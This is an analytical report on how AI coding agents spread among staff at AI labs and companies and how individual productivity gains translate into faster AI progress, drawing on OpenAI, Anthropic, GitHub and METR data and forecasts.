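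When the rollout order is random, the people still waiting are a fair comparison for those who go first. The company can also see how gains change with practice. If previously light users start slowly but catch up with heavy users after six months, their late start explains the earlier gap. If the gap remains after a year, differences between people or their work are a more likely explanation.

An AI lab can't randomly assign access to coding agents in general, because nearly all its staff already have them. It could do so with a new internal model or a new system for running teams of agents. But a lab competing with others would be reluctant to keep a better model from half its researchers for six months. A two-week delay would be easier to justify, but the experiment would measure only what people gain before they have had much practice.

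### Following people who change teams

Labs could help test whether heavy users are self-selected by looking at staff who change teams, using records they may already have. Suppose an engineer's agents run for two hours a day, which is typical for their team, and the engineer moves to a team where ten hours is typical. If their agents' running time rises to eight hours, the move has closed three-quarters of the gap, so most of the difference between the teams must come from their work, tools or habits. If it stays at two hours, the difference probably comes from the people on each team.

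To separate the effect of the work from the effect of habits, the lab could look at people who move between teams that do similar work. An engineer who moves from one infrastructure team to another and starts using AI much more has probably picked up new habits or better tools. If a researcher's use falls when they switch from building experiments to interpreting them, the change in work is probably the reason.

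Selection is a problem here too, because people may change teams to work with AI more. The lab could check whether their use was rising before they moved, or study only people who moved because of a reorganisation. It would also need to check whether the extra use produced anything of value, because someone who joins a team where everyone runs ten agents may start running ten just to fit in.

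## Do heavy users' habits spread to their colleagues?

Coding agents can spread through a lab quickly. At OpenAI, lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex in January 2026, but by early May it generated about three-quarters of their AI output. There is much less evidence that heavy users' gains spread too. At Amazon and Meta, pressure to use AI led some employees to inflate their token counts with pointless tasks.

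### Why early users might show what comes next

The idea that early users foreshadow later ones is much older than AI. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers described how new practices, such as planting hybrid corn, spread through a community. A few people try the practice, their neighbours watch the results, and adoption speeds up once respected members of the community take it up. Rogers called the first 2.5% of adopters "innovators" and the next 13.5% "early adopters". If AI use follows this pattern, an engineer who runs ten agents today is just further along the same path as everyone else.

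Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, described "lead users" in 1986 as people who have a need months or years before most of the market does. They often build their own solution because they would gain so much from having one. Von Hippel advised companies to study these people to learn what ordinary customers would want later. A researcher who wrote a script to run agents overnight before any product could do it would be a lead user.

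The main objection is that early users want different things from the majority. Geoffrey Moore, a consultant, argued in *Crossing the Chasm* (1991) that enthusiasts put up with a rough tool if it gives them an advantage, while most people want something reliable that fits the way they already work. A product can therefore succeed with enthusiasts and then stall. Rogers didn't think there was a sharp break between early and later adopters.

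Even if most colleagues adopt heavy users' habits, they may gain less from them. Von Hippel's lead users are by definition people who benefit more than most people from a solution, so their gains are a poor guide to what everyone else will get.

### How Codex spread through OpenAI

Johnston and colleagues recorded how quickly the average employee in each department moved from ChatGPT to Codex.

| Codex's share of output tokens | Average engineer | Average lawyer or recruiter |
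|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 50% | Close to 0% |
| Early April 2026 | Over 90% | About 20% |
| Early May 2026 | Over 90% | About 75% |
| June 2026 | 99% | Over 85% |

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025, so engineers took at most nine months to pass the halfway mark. Lawyers and recruiters went from almost nothing to three-quarters in about four months, with most of the increase in the last month.

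The switch may have been even more sudden than it looks in the table. Each share covers the previous 28 days, so even if a department had dropped ChatGPT for Codex overnight, its share would have kept rising for four weeks. OpenAI's economists said in a discussion published in July (OpenAI, 2026) that whole departments had switched within two or three weeks.

However, counting tokens makes the switch look more complete than it was. If a request to Codex generates ten times as many tokens as a request to ChatGPT, a lawyer who sends one request in 40 to Codex would generate about 20% of their tokens there, and a lawyer who sends one in four would generate about 77%. The legal team could therefore have generated 75% of its tokens in Codex while still sending most of its requests to ChatGPT.

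Still, this is good evidence that an agent can spread from enthusiasts to the majority. People who choose to work at OpenAI are probably keener on AI than most lawyers, but that was also true in January, when they hardly used Codex, so it doesn't by itself explain the change in the spring.

The share of tokens that lawyers generate with Codex is weaker evidence that they picked up the heaviest users' habits. A lawyer who has one agent at a time revise contracts could generate 90% of their tokens with Codex without working like an engineer who supervises ten agents.

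### What carried the habit over

OpenAI's economists gave much of the credit to "champions", enthusiastic people within each team who promoted Codex and showed others how they used it. They also mentioned encouragement from leadership and everyday conversations between colleagues. OpenAI held training sessions during the same months.

At Microsoft, too, colleagues' use predicted who would try a coding agent better than seniority did. This doesn't prove that people copied each other, since members of a team also share a manager and do similar work.

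One of the economists at OpenAI's event had written and tested all their code by hand in their previous job. They joined OpenAI in January, and by July they had not written any code by hand for a couple of months. This is only one person, who had chosen to work at an AI lab, but it shows how fast a new workplace can change someone's habits.

Skills are saved instructions that an agent can reuse, and they let people share a way of working without teaching it. A data scientist at the event demonstrated a skill that her team wrote for its weekly report on business metrics. The skill records which metrics matter, how the team defines them, where to find trustworthy data and how to lay out the report. A new colleague can produce a decent first draft by naming the skill in a one-line request.

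A manager in OpenAI's sales organisation had a 2,400-word skill about one of the operations he managed. When Codex made a mistake in a sequence of sales emails, his team updated the relevant skill to keep it from happening again. Everyone who used that skill then benefited from the correction, even if they had never seen the mistake.

But a skill can't pass on all of an expert's knowledge. The data scientist still checked whether the data looked right and whether Codex's explanation matched what the team knew. A colleague who ran the same skill without that knowledge would get the same draft but might miss its errors.

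In a given week, 96.2% of Codex users at OpenAI use skills, but someone who makes one picture with a built-in skill counts the same as someone who uses five skills written by their team. Johnston and colleagues report that custom skills, which users or their teams write, were more common at OpenAI than among its customers.

OpenAI's staff could also use as much AI as they wanted. A recruiter could give Codex a job it would probably fail at and not worry about the bill. That makes it easier to find out what an agent is good for, which matters most for people whose work the tool wasn't designed for.

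### Was it just a better tool?

Codex improved too. At first it worked only from the command line, which few lawyers would have wanted to use. OpenAI later released desktop apps for Mac and Windows and an update for office work.

OpenAI's business customers are a useful comparison because they got the improved product without the internal campaign. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at these companies grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in recruiting, but only fivefold in engineering, according to OpenAI. Lawyers outside OpenAI were evidently also finding Codex more useful or easier to use than before.

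Even so, the average legal employee at these companies generated only 1.9% of their output tokens with Codex in June, compared with over 85% at OpenAI. The model and the product were much the same, so most of the difference must come from the workplaces or the people in them. Johnston and colleagues make a similar argument, pointing to differences in access to files, managers' expectations and employees' skills.

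The comparison can't show which part of OpenAI's campaign mattered, because training, champions, shared skills and unlimited use all reached the same people at about the same time. A company that copied only the training might get very little from it.

### The heaviest users kept moving

While the legal team was catching up with engineering, OpenAI's heaviest users were also increasing their use. Between 7 April and mid-June, daily agent running time at the 99th percentile rose by nearly 88%, to about 71 hours. Running time at lower percentiles rose by a larger percentage but by fewer hours.

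The gap between the heaviest users and the median employee therefore grew in hours but shrank as a ratio. The 99th percentile must have been about 38 hours in April. If the median also grew by more than 88%, it rose from below 1.4 hours in April to 2.5 in June. The gap grew from about 37 hours to more than 68. The heaviest users ran their agents for 28 times as long as the median employee in June, down from a higher multiple in April.

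The ratio is probably the better guide to whether others are catching up, because AI use tends to grow exponentially. If the median doubled every two months, it would pass 71 hours in about ten months. In practice, many employees would run out of useful work for their agents long before then. A recruiter with 20 open positions may have only a few hours of work a day that an agent could do.

These percentiles also don't track individuals over time. The person at the 99th percentile in June may have been a moderate user in April who then copied a colleague, or someone who was near the top all along. OpenAI could find out which is more common by checking how many of April's typical users had reached April's top level by June.

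By the summer, the most intensive way of working had spread to roughly 10% of OpenAI's own Codex users, who had more than ten agents running at once at some point in a typical week, according to the company's economists. Most external users never ran two at once.

### Two polls at Anthropic

Output gains that were once unusual seem to have become normal in Anthropic's staff surveys. In August 2025, about one respondent in seven said that Claude had more than doubled their output. In March 2026, the typical respondent to another poll reported about four times the output they would have had without AI, although Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. We should see this pattern if heavy users come first and everyone else follows.

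But the model had also changed, and Mythos Preview could do much longer tasks by itself than Claude Opus 4. Copying the August power users may not have been enough to reach 4x. If most of them had gained between 2x and 3x with Opus 4, a colleague who learned to work exactly as they did would have gained about the same.

A better model can raise everyone's gains without anybody learning from anybody else. Suppose five colleagues reported these gains:

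| | Ana | Ben | Cai | Dee | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.5x | 1.8x | 3x |
| March, if a better model helped everyone | 3x | 3.5x | 4x | 5x | 9x |
| March, if the others also caught up with Eli | 3.8x | 3.9x | 4x | 4.1x | 4.2x |

In both cases, the median in March is 4x and everyone has at least matched Eli's August gain, so that gain was an early sign of theirs. But Eli's habits spread only in the case where the differences between the five almost disappeared. In the other case, Eli is still far ahead, and Eli's current gain would be a poor guide to what the others could achieve with the same model.

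Answers to Anthropic's March poll varied widely, so its research staff had not all caught up with the colleagues who were furthest ahead. We can't tell whether they had partly caught up, because the August form had a single option for all gains above 100%.

The polls also differed in that the August survey covered engineers and researchers from across the company, including product teams, while the March poll covered only research teams. Anthropic could remove part of this difference by using only the August respondents who said on its form that they mainly did research.

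The questions differed too. The March poll's instructions limited answers to projects people would have worked on anyway. In August, Anthropic's staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. If people followed the March instructions, their answers should have been lower, so the change in wording doesn't necessarily exaggerate the rise.

Surveys that ask the same people about two dates avoid some of these problems. In August 2025, Anthropic's respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it raised their productivity by 50%. For a year earlier, they recalled figures of 28% and 20%. METR's respondents reported that their value gain rose from 1.3x to 2x over a year.

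Both surveys suggest slower growth than a rise from 1.5x to 4x in seven months. Respondents' memories may be unreliable, and most of METR's respondents don't work at AI labs. The averages also don't show whether light users were catching up or the heaviest users were raising the average.

### A widening gap between companies

The gap in usage between OpenAI's heaviest-using business customers and the rest widened in the first half of 2026. Each month, OpenAI ranks these companies by output tokens per active user. In January, the top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as companies in the middle of the ranking. By June, the top tenth generated 8.3 times as many. The gap was largest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and smallest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

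The typical company had access to the same models as the leaders, yet its token use only roughly doubled or tripled over the past year. This counts against the idea that heavy use spreads by itself. But habits may spread less easily between companies than between colleagues, because rivals don't share files or sit in the same meetings.

In OpenAI's figures, the top tenth of companies in June were further ahead than the top tenth in January had been. This doesn't show that one group kept increasing its lead, because the figures don't track the same companies from January to June. A company that led in January but whose use then stayed flat would have dropped out of the top tenth, and a company whose use had just risen sharply would have replaced it.

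Much of the gap could also come from the switch to agents. Suppose a Codex user generates 20 times as many tokens as a ChatGPT user. A company where 5% of users have switched to Codex would average 1.95 times as many tokens per person as a company where everyone uses ChatGPT. A company where 80% have switched would average 16.2 times as many. The second company would generate 8.3 times as many tokens per person as the first, even if Codex users at both worked the same way.

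In that case, the gap could close quickly. OpenAI's engineers and lawyers were also far apart in January 2026, and the gap between them had been widening over the previous few months. When adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, as Rogers described, early groups pull ahead before later groups start to catch up.

But some companies may never catch up, because the leaders differ from them in more than how early they adopted AI. At companies in the top tenth, 19% of weekly users used skills, compared with 3% at typical companies. OpenAI also found that American public companies that had bought its business product had more assets and employees, and invested more in research, than those that hadn't. A small company without organised data or spare staff to run training can't fix that by waiting.

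Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), a survey of 20,000 office workers in ten countries who use AI, suggests that the benefit people get from AI depends on their organisation as well as their own skill. About 10% of them had strong AI skills but got little support from their organisations in using them. Organisational factors such as culture and managers' support accounted for 67% of the benefit people reported from AI, and individual factors such as mindset for 32%.

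These percentages are less reliable than they look. The same people rated their managers, their own attitudes and the benefits of AI, so someone who was happy at work may have given high ratings to all three. Microsoft also sells organisations AI and advice on how to reorganise around it. However, the survey fits the evidence from OpenAI, where departments changed together and quickly.

### Mandates and leaderboards

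Some employers have tried to speed up the spread of AI use by rewarding or requiring it. The case for this is reasonable. In *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, who says most people won't try something new without an incentive. But Luria also warns that people will use more of a resource if their employer tells them that using it will bring success.

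This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Token counts are especially vulnerable because anyone can raise them by giving an agent a pointless job.

A group of Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by the tokens they used on Kiro, the company's internal coding platform. In May 2026, the Financial Times reported that some staff were running trivial tasks to climb it. Amazon had told employees that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching anyway. 404 Media spoke to employees who admitted cheating, including one who said they did it after managers told them they weren't using AI enough.

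Amazon shut down its KiroRank leaderboard on 29 May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to the Miami Herald. The company said the leaderboard had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI, though some employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost.

According to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, Amazon replaced token counts with "normalised deployments", a measure of how regularly developers use AI for meaningful code. This is harder to fake, but it still measures use. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* reports that, in guidelines issued in October, Amazon told its engineers that using more tokens doesn't mean delivering more value and that AI would remain central to software engineering.

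Meta's leaderboard had similar problems, but the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had a good reason to encourage heavy use. Roytburg reports that Bosworth claimed his best engineer was spending the equivalent of the engineer's own salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result.

Even if that is true, others shouldn't necessarily do the same. An engineer who costs twice as much and produces five times as much is a bargain, but a colleague who spends just as much on tokens might produce only 20% more. Bosworth was describing his best engineer, who may have been unusually good at finding valuable work for agents to do.

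The Miami Herald wrote that the results big technology companies expected from heavier AI use had not followed. The cheating at Amazon and Meta is clear evidence that some of the counted use was worthless, but it doesn't show how much. A few people could have greatly inflated the totals. If ten people in a department of 1,000 each use 100 times as many tokens as everyone else, they nearly double the department's total. The other 990 may be using AI sensibly and getting a lot from it.

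OpenAI also has a leaderboard of employees' token use, so some of the growth in its usage figures could have the same cause. The leaderboard is more likely to affect the running times of the heaviest users than the change in the legal department, where the average person moved most of their AI output to Codex.

### When use spreads without the gains

OpenAI's records show that its lawyers took up agents, but not whether they finished contracts sooner or made fewer mistakes.

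In one of OpenAI's own examples, its economics team received about 500 applications for a research programme in one enormous spreadsheet. The chief of staff used Codex to turn it into a website where colleagues could read and rate the applications, which is impressive for someone with no programming experience. But an economist on the team said they would have managed with the spreadsheet, which would have been unpleasant but fine. The website made the review faster and more careful, which is worth much less than it would have cost to hire someone to build the site.

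Johnston and colleagues describe a field experiment by Dillon and others that gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The tool saved them a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that it changed how many tasks they did or which ones. It was much less capable than today's agents, but the experiment still shows that people can adopt AI and save time while carrying on with the same job.

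Gains may take longer to spread than use does. Johnston and colleagues compare agents to electric motors, drawing on the economic historian Paul David. Many factories first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else. The larger gains came when they gave machines their own small motors and rearranged the factory floor, which took decades. A legal team that uses agents to draft the same documents for the same meetings may be at a similar first stage.

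Reorganising office work should be faster than rebuilding a factory. A team can try a new way of reviewing contracts and drop it within a week. But it still has to find a better way of working, and lawyers may not be able to copy what works for engineers.

Anthropic has the best evidence that gains have spread beyond a few enthusiasts. It reports that merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67% when it introduced Claude Code across its engineering organisation. A few heavy users could have produced most of that rise, and smaller pull requests would also have increased the count. But Wilmers and colleagues also found that output rose within individual employees' records, which is harder to explain if only the first users benefited.

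Gains can also shrink as more people work the same way. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck because its staff now produce so much code. Suppose a team of ten engineers can review 20 changes a day, and each engineer writes one. If one engineer starts using agents and writes five, the team has 14 changes to review, and all five can be merged. If all ten write five, the team can review only 20 of the 50 changes, and each engineer gets an average of two merged. The review limit has then cut the first engineer's gain from fivefold to twofold.

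## How much faster does the whole lab go?

A lab speeds up less than its researchers do because their work still has to wait for reviewers, decisions and computing power. By rough estimates, both disputed, AI made Anthropic's researchers two to three times as productive in mid-2026 and the lab's overall progress about 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast.

### When only the coding gets faster

Suppose a team has ten engineers who each work 40 hours a week. Each code change takes six hours to write and four to review. With six people writing and four reviewing, the team finishes 40 changes a week.

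AI then halves the writing time, which doubles each writer's output. The six writers now produce 80 changes a week, but the four reviewers still get through only 40, so the team finishes as much as before.

The team can do better by moving people from writing to reviewing. A change now takes seven hours to write and review, so ten engineers who divided their time perfectly could finish 57 changes a week, 43% more than before. If writing took no time, all ten would review and the team would finish 100 a week. But if AI-written changes took five hours to review instead of four, the gain from halving the writing time would fall from 43% to 25%.

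Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law: when one part of a process gets faster, the other parts limit the total gain. Anthropic says it has already met this limit in code review. AI can help there too, but only partly. In a test on past changes, the company found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, and people would still have had to find the rest.

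Computing power is harder to increase than reviewing time. If a lab's chips can run 20 large experiments a month and its researchers already propose 20 good ones, preparing experiments faster doesn't let the lab run more of them. It may still help, because researchers can try more ideas at a small scale and save the large runs for the best. But the benefits of some ideas only appear at full scale, which is one reason Anthropic gives for expecting its overall progress to speed up much less than its staff's work does.

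A heavy user's effect on the lab therefore depends on where they work in this process. An engineer who uses agents to stop training runs from crashing saves time for everyone waiting for the results, but one who doubles the number of changes waiting for review may slow down colleagues whose changes are in the same queue.

### Writing code and shipping it

The best evidence on how much extra code turns into finished software comes from outside the labs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public activity and Microsoft's internal records to identify when each person first used an AI coding tool.

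They compared each new user with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. Current non-users would have been a less reliable comparison, because some probably use AI without leaving a public trace. People also tend to try new tools when they are busy, so the comparison developer had to have submitted a pull request on the matching date. The table shows how much output had risen relative to each person's own earlier average 21 to 30 weeks after they started.

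| Measure of output | Code completion | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Interactive agents, such as Claude Code, work alongside the developer. Demirer and colleagues also studied agents that work alone and return a finished pull request. They estimate that all three kinds of tool together led developers to change 17 times as many lines of code but publish only 1.3 times as many releases.

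Some of the drop comes from AI writing longer code. But this can't explain why releases rose so much less than pull requests, since longer code doesn't increase the number of either.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the code-completion results. In the model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work. The best fit had an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, of 0.25. Zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. With the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if people did no extra work at the later stages.

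Agents did better than this model predicts because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The gap between writing and shipping code could narrow further as AI does more of the reviewing and testing.

The figure for releases is the least certain in the table. It covers only developers who had published a release shortly before they started using the tool. Releases rose by 29% for users of Claude Code but hardly at all for users of GitHub's agent or Codex. A release can also contain more than it used to, so counting releases may understate the gain. On the other hand, people may start using an agent just as they begin a big project. When Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, commits rose by 23%, so some of the increase measured for AI tools may have other causes.

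These averages also count every developer equally, but a lab's progress depends on their combined output. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. Suppose one person goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, measured the effect of AI tools on whole companies. Using records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, assigned tasks and meetings, they compared firms that adopted the tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks and projects they finished did not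 clearly increase, and Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% from coding agents.

They traced the problem to code review. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The tasks don't seem to have grown, so larger tasks probably aren't hiding a gain.

The rise in code was much smaller than Demirer and colleagues found, probably in part because a firm's average includes engineers who hardly use the agents it buys. An average that includes light users is the right one for a lab that wants to know its total gain. But the data end in March 2026, and few of these firms would have had models as good as Anthropic's or staff who used them as much as Anthropic's do. An AI lab's main product is also a better model rather than a finished feature, and an experiment can contribute to that even if nobody ships the code.

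### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

No lab has published a count of finished research, so estimates for labs have to start from something else. In July 2026, Kwa started from the amount of code Anthropic merges. Anthropic reports that the number of lines merged per person stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose. It reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. (In one place Anthropic gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which would make the rise since 2024 slightly larger.)

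Kwa's simplest model treats research as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, reading and meetings. It assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI speeds up nothing but coding:

**researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83x**

Because of the square root, each extra piece of code adds less research than the last. With the same amount of thinking, four times the code gives twice the research, and eight times the code gives 2.83 times the research.

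The assumption that coding takes half of researchers' time is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The same formula would give 2x if coding took a third of their time and 4x if it took two-thirds.

The result depends much less on how well code can replace other kinds of research work. Kwa tested this by varying the elasticity of substitution, the same kind of measure that Demirer and colleagues used.

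| Elasticity between code and other work | How much faster coding must be to explain eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If extra code isn't much use without extra thinking, researchers will spend less time coding. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would have freed a lot of time for thinking. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel out, partly by luck, because they cancel best when code output has risen about 7.4 times.

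The GitHub study's elasticity of 0.25 is hard to reconcile with the eightfold increase in code at Anthropic. With that value, Anthropic's researchers could have produced eight times the code only if coding had become more than 250 times faster. The two elasticities don't measure quite the same thing, since the GitHub study's describes the stages of producing software and Kwa's describes how a researcher divides their time. But the mismatch suggests that either Anthropic's researchers make better use of extra code than most developers, or much of the extra code is worth less than Kwa's model assumes.

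### Corrections to the estimate

AI probably speeds up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa therefore divided code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumed that the speedup for high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speedup for low-stakes code. For example, if researchers used to spend 70% of their coding time on low-stakes code, AI would have to make that code about 14 times faster to write and high-stakes code 2.4 times faster, and researcher uplift would be 2.39x. The uplift ranges from 2.33x to 2.66x across the low-stakes shares Kwa considered plausible, from 30% to 90%.

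Wordier code lowers the estimate further. In METR's early-2025 experiment, the middle estimate was that AI made code 1.83 times as long. If the same is true at Anthropic, eight times as many lines would be equivalent to about 4.4 times as much code without the added length, and researcher uplift would fall to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

Kwa doubts that the correction for wordiness should be much bigger than this. By late 2025, AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, and output per person was 2.5 times the old level. The newer models were not much wordier, so most of the later increase to eight times was probably real code. Some of that code may not have been worth writing, though, and researchers may spend too long coding because it has become more fun.

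Other corrections would raise the estimate. If AI also made the rest of research 1.3 times faster, Kwa's simplest figure would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. The eightfold figure is a quarterly average, and Kwa thinks output was more than ten times the old level by the end of the quarter.

The formula also needs correcting if a few heavy users write most of the code, because it uses the average increase, as if everyone's code had grown eightfold. If half of the researchers merged 15 times as much code as before and the other half merged the same amount, the average increase would still be eightfold, but the average uplift would be 2.44x. If one researcher in ten merged 71 times as much and the other nine merged the same amount, the average uplift would be only 1.74x. These examples assume that all the researchers were equally productive before AI and that each benefits only from their own code.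 The average uplift would be higher if one person built a tool for the whole team.

Anthropic hasn't published how the increase was distributed. Kwa's central guess of about 2.5x is reasonable if the increase was fairly even, but too high if it came mostly from a few people. Kwa presents the assumptions and the conclusion as personal opinion and says others at METR disagree.

### From researchers to AI progress

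To convert researcher uplift into a speedup in AI progress, Kwa uses a rule from Greenblatt that also takes account of computing power:

**speedup in AI progress = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45**

Kwa holds computing power constant to isolate the effect of AI tools. An uplift of 2.83x then makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5x.

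By the same rule, average output in the imaginary lab described earlier would rise from 1.38x to nearly 2x if everyone worked the way its heaviest users do.

| Case | Researcher uplift | Speedup in AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary lab, gains don't spread | 1.38x | 1.2x |
| Imaginary lab, gains spread to everyone | 2x | 1.5x |
| Kwa, uneven gains and wordier code | 1.84–2.08x | 1.4–1.5x |
| Kwa, uneven gains only | 2.33–2.66x | 1.6–1.7x |
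| Kwa, simplest model | 2.83x | 1.8x |

Progress that would take the imaginary lab 24 months without AI would take about 20 months if the gains stayed with the heavy users, and about 16 if they spread. These estimates treat average output as researcher uplift, which is only roughly right when people depend on each other's work.

The exponent of 0.55 is uncertain. Greenblatt and Anthropic disagreed in April about how much uplift would double the pace of progress, and Greenblatt thought the model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, would produce a third figure. If progress follows a rule of the same form, each figure implies a different exponent.

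| Source of the estimate | Uplift needed to double the pace | Implied exponent | Speedup if uplift is 2.83x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's rule, as used by Kwa | 3.5x | 0.55 | 1.8x |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 5x | 0.43 | 1.6x |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Greenblatt | 8x | 0.33 | 1.4x |
| Anthropic | 40x | 0.19 | 1.2x |

With Anthropic's exponent, the imaginary lab would make progress only 6% faster if the gains stayed with the heavy users and 14% faster if the gains spread. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation. The table's figures for how much a lab gains from faster researchers differ by more than Kwa's corrections change the estimate of the researchers' speed.

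Computing power is also growing, tripling every year according to Kwa. By Greenblatt's rule, that would multiply the pace of progress by about 1.6 each year even without better AI tools. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, progress would be about five times as fast, but AI's help with research would account for only a factor of two.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

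Anthropic's safety policy sets two tests for whether AI has automated the company's research to a dangerous degree. The first is whether a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is whether AI has dramatically accelerated progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. Acceleration from growth in staff or computing power doesn't count.

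Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying, when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, that the acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI and was mostly in engineering rather than research judgment. This fits Kwa's estimate, since a researcher uplift of 2.83x would also leave progress below 2x. Kwa doesn't find that reassuring, because by Greenblatt's rule the company would reach its threshold only at an uplift of about 3.5x, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90% of the coding.

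Anthropic's models had begun to improve faster. The company combines their scores on many benchmarks into a single index, which had risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the recent period as before, depending on the date Anthropic chose as the start of that period. Anthropic attributed the speedup to advances that its researchers had made without much help from AI. It based that conclusion on interviews with the people involved and kept the details of the advances confidential, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

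It also argued that the faster improvement reflected help from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview, whose own effect would appear only in later models. Greenblatt thought this argument supported the opposite conclusion, because if weaker models had already sped up the work, a stronger one should speed it up more.

In September, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling, but it was less confident than before. It reported early signs of possible acceleration and warned that its measures lag, so a very recent change would be hard to detect. It interpreted Mythos Preview as a single jump, after which its models returned to improving at the old rate.

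This seems to conflict with METR's November estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. But a single jump can look like faster growth over a short period. If an index normally rises ten points a year but jumps an extra eight in one year, it appears to be growing 1.8 times as fast over that year, but only 1.4 times as fast over two years. Data from more models would help distinguish a single jump from sustained faster growth.

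AI could also be making a lab's researchers much more productive than they would be without it, even if the lab improves its models no faster than it did the year before. Anthropic believes its staff's use of recent models has been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. If research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, the company might have slowed down without AI.

### How forecasters use these numbers

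In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project used uplift estimates to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive. It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's simplest method subtracts one from the current coding uplift and assumes the result doubles at a steady rate.

One author estimated that coding uplift was 2x, with the gain above 1x doubling every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20x. That gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to the first half of 2028.

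The doubling time is based partly on Anthropic's staff surveys, which the project read as showing uplift rising from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. At that rate, the gain above 1x doubles about every two months. The project lengthened this to three and a half months because Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement, and this author lengthened it further to five. Starting instead from 1.5x, Anthropic's published average for August 2025, would give a doubling time of about 2.7 months before any adjustment.

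The author accepted that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their gains, but pointed out that this wouldn't distort the growth rate unless the overestimate was increasing. That holds only if the surveys are comparable, but Anthropic asked different groups different questions.

The project's method also uses one number for all of a lab's engineers. Suppose two labs both have an average coding uplift of 2x. In one, AI doubles every engineer's output. In the other, AI multiplies the output of a tenth of the engineers by 11 and doesn't change the output of the rest. The method makes the same forecast for both labs. But the second lab could speed up a great deal without a better model if its other engineers learned to work like the top tenth. If their work doesn't suit AI, the lab might not speed up until the models improve.

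In November 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. Everyone who wrote the update now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one lab. An estimate for a whole lab already includes the effects of light users, review queues and shortages of computing power, so it doesn't require any assumption about typical staff. But it doesn't show how many people the speedup comes from, and other labs may not have gained as much.
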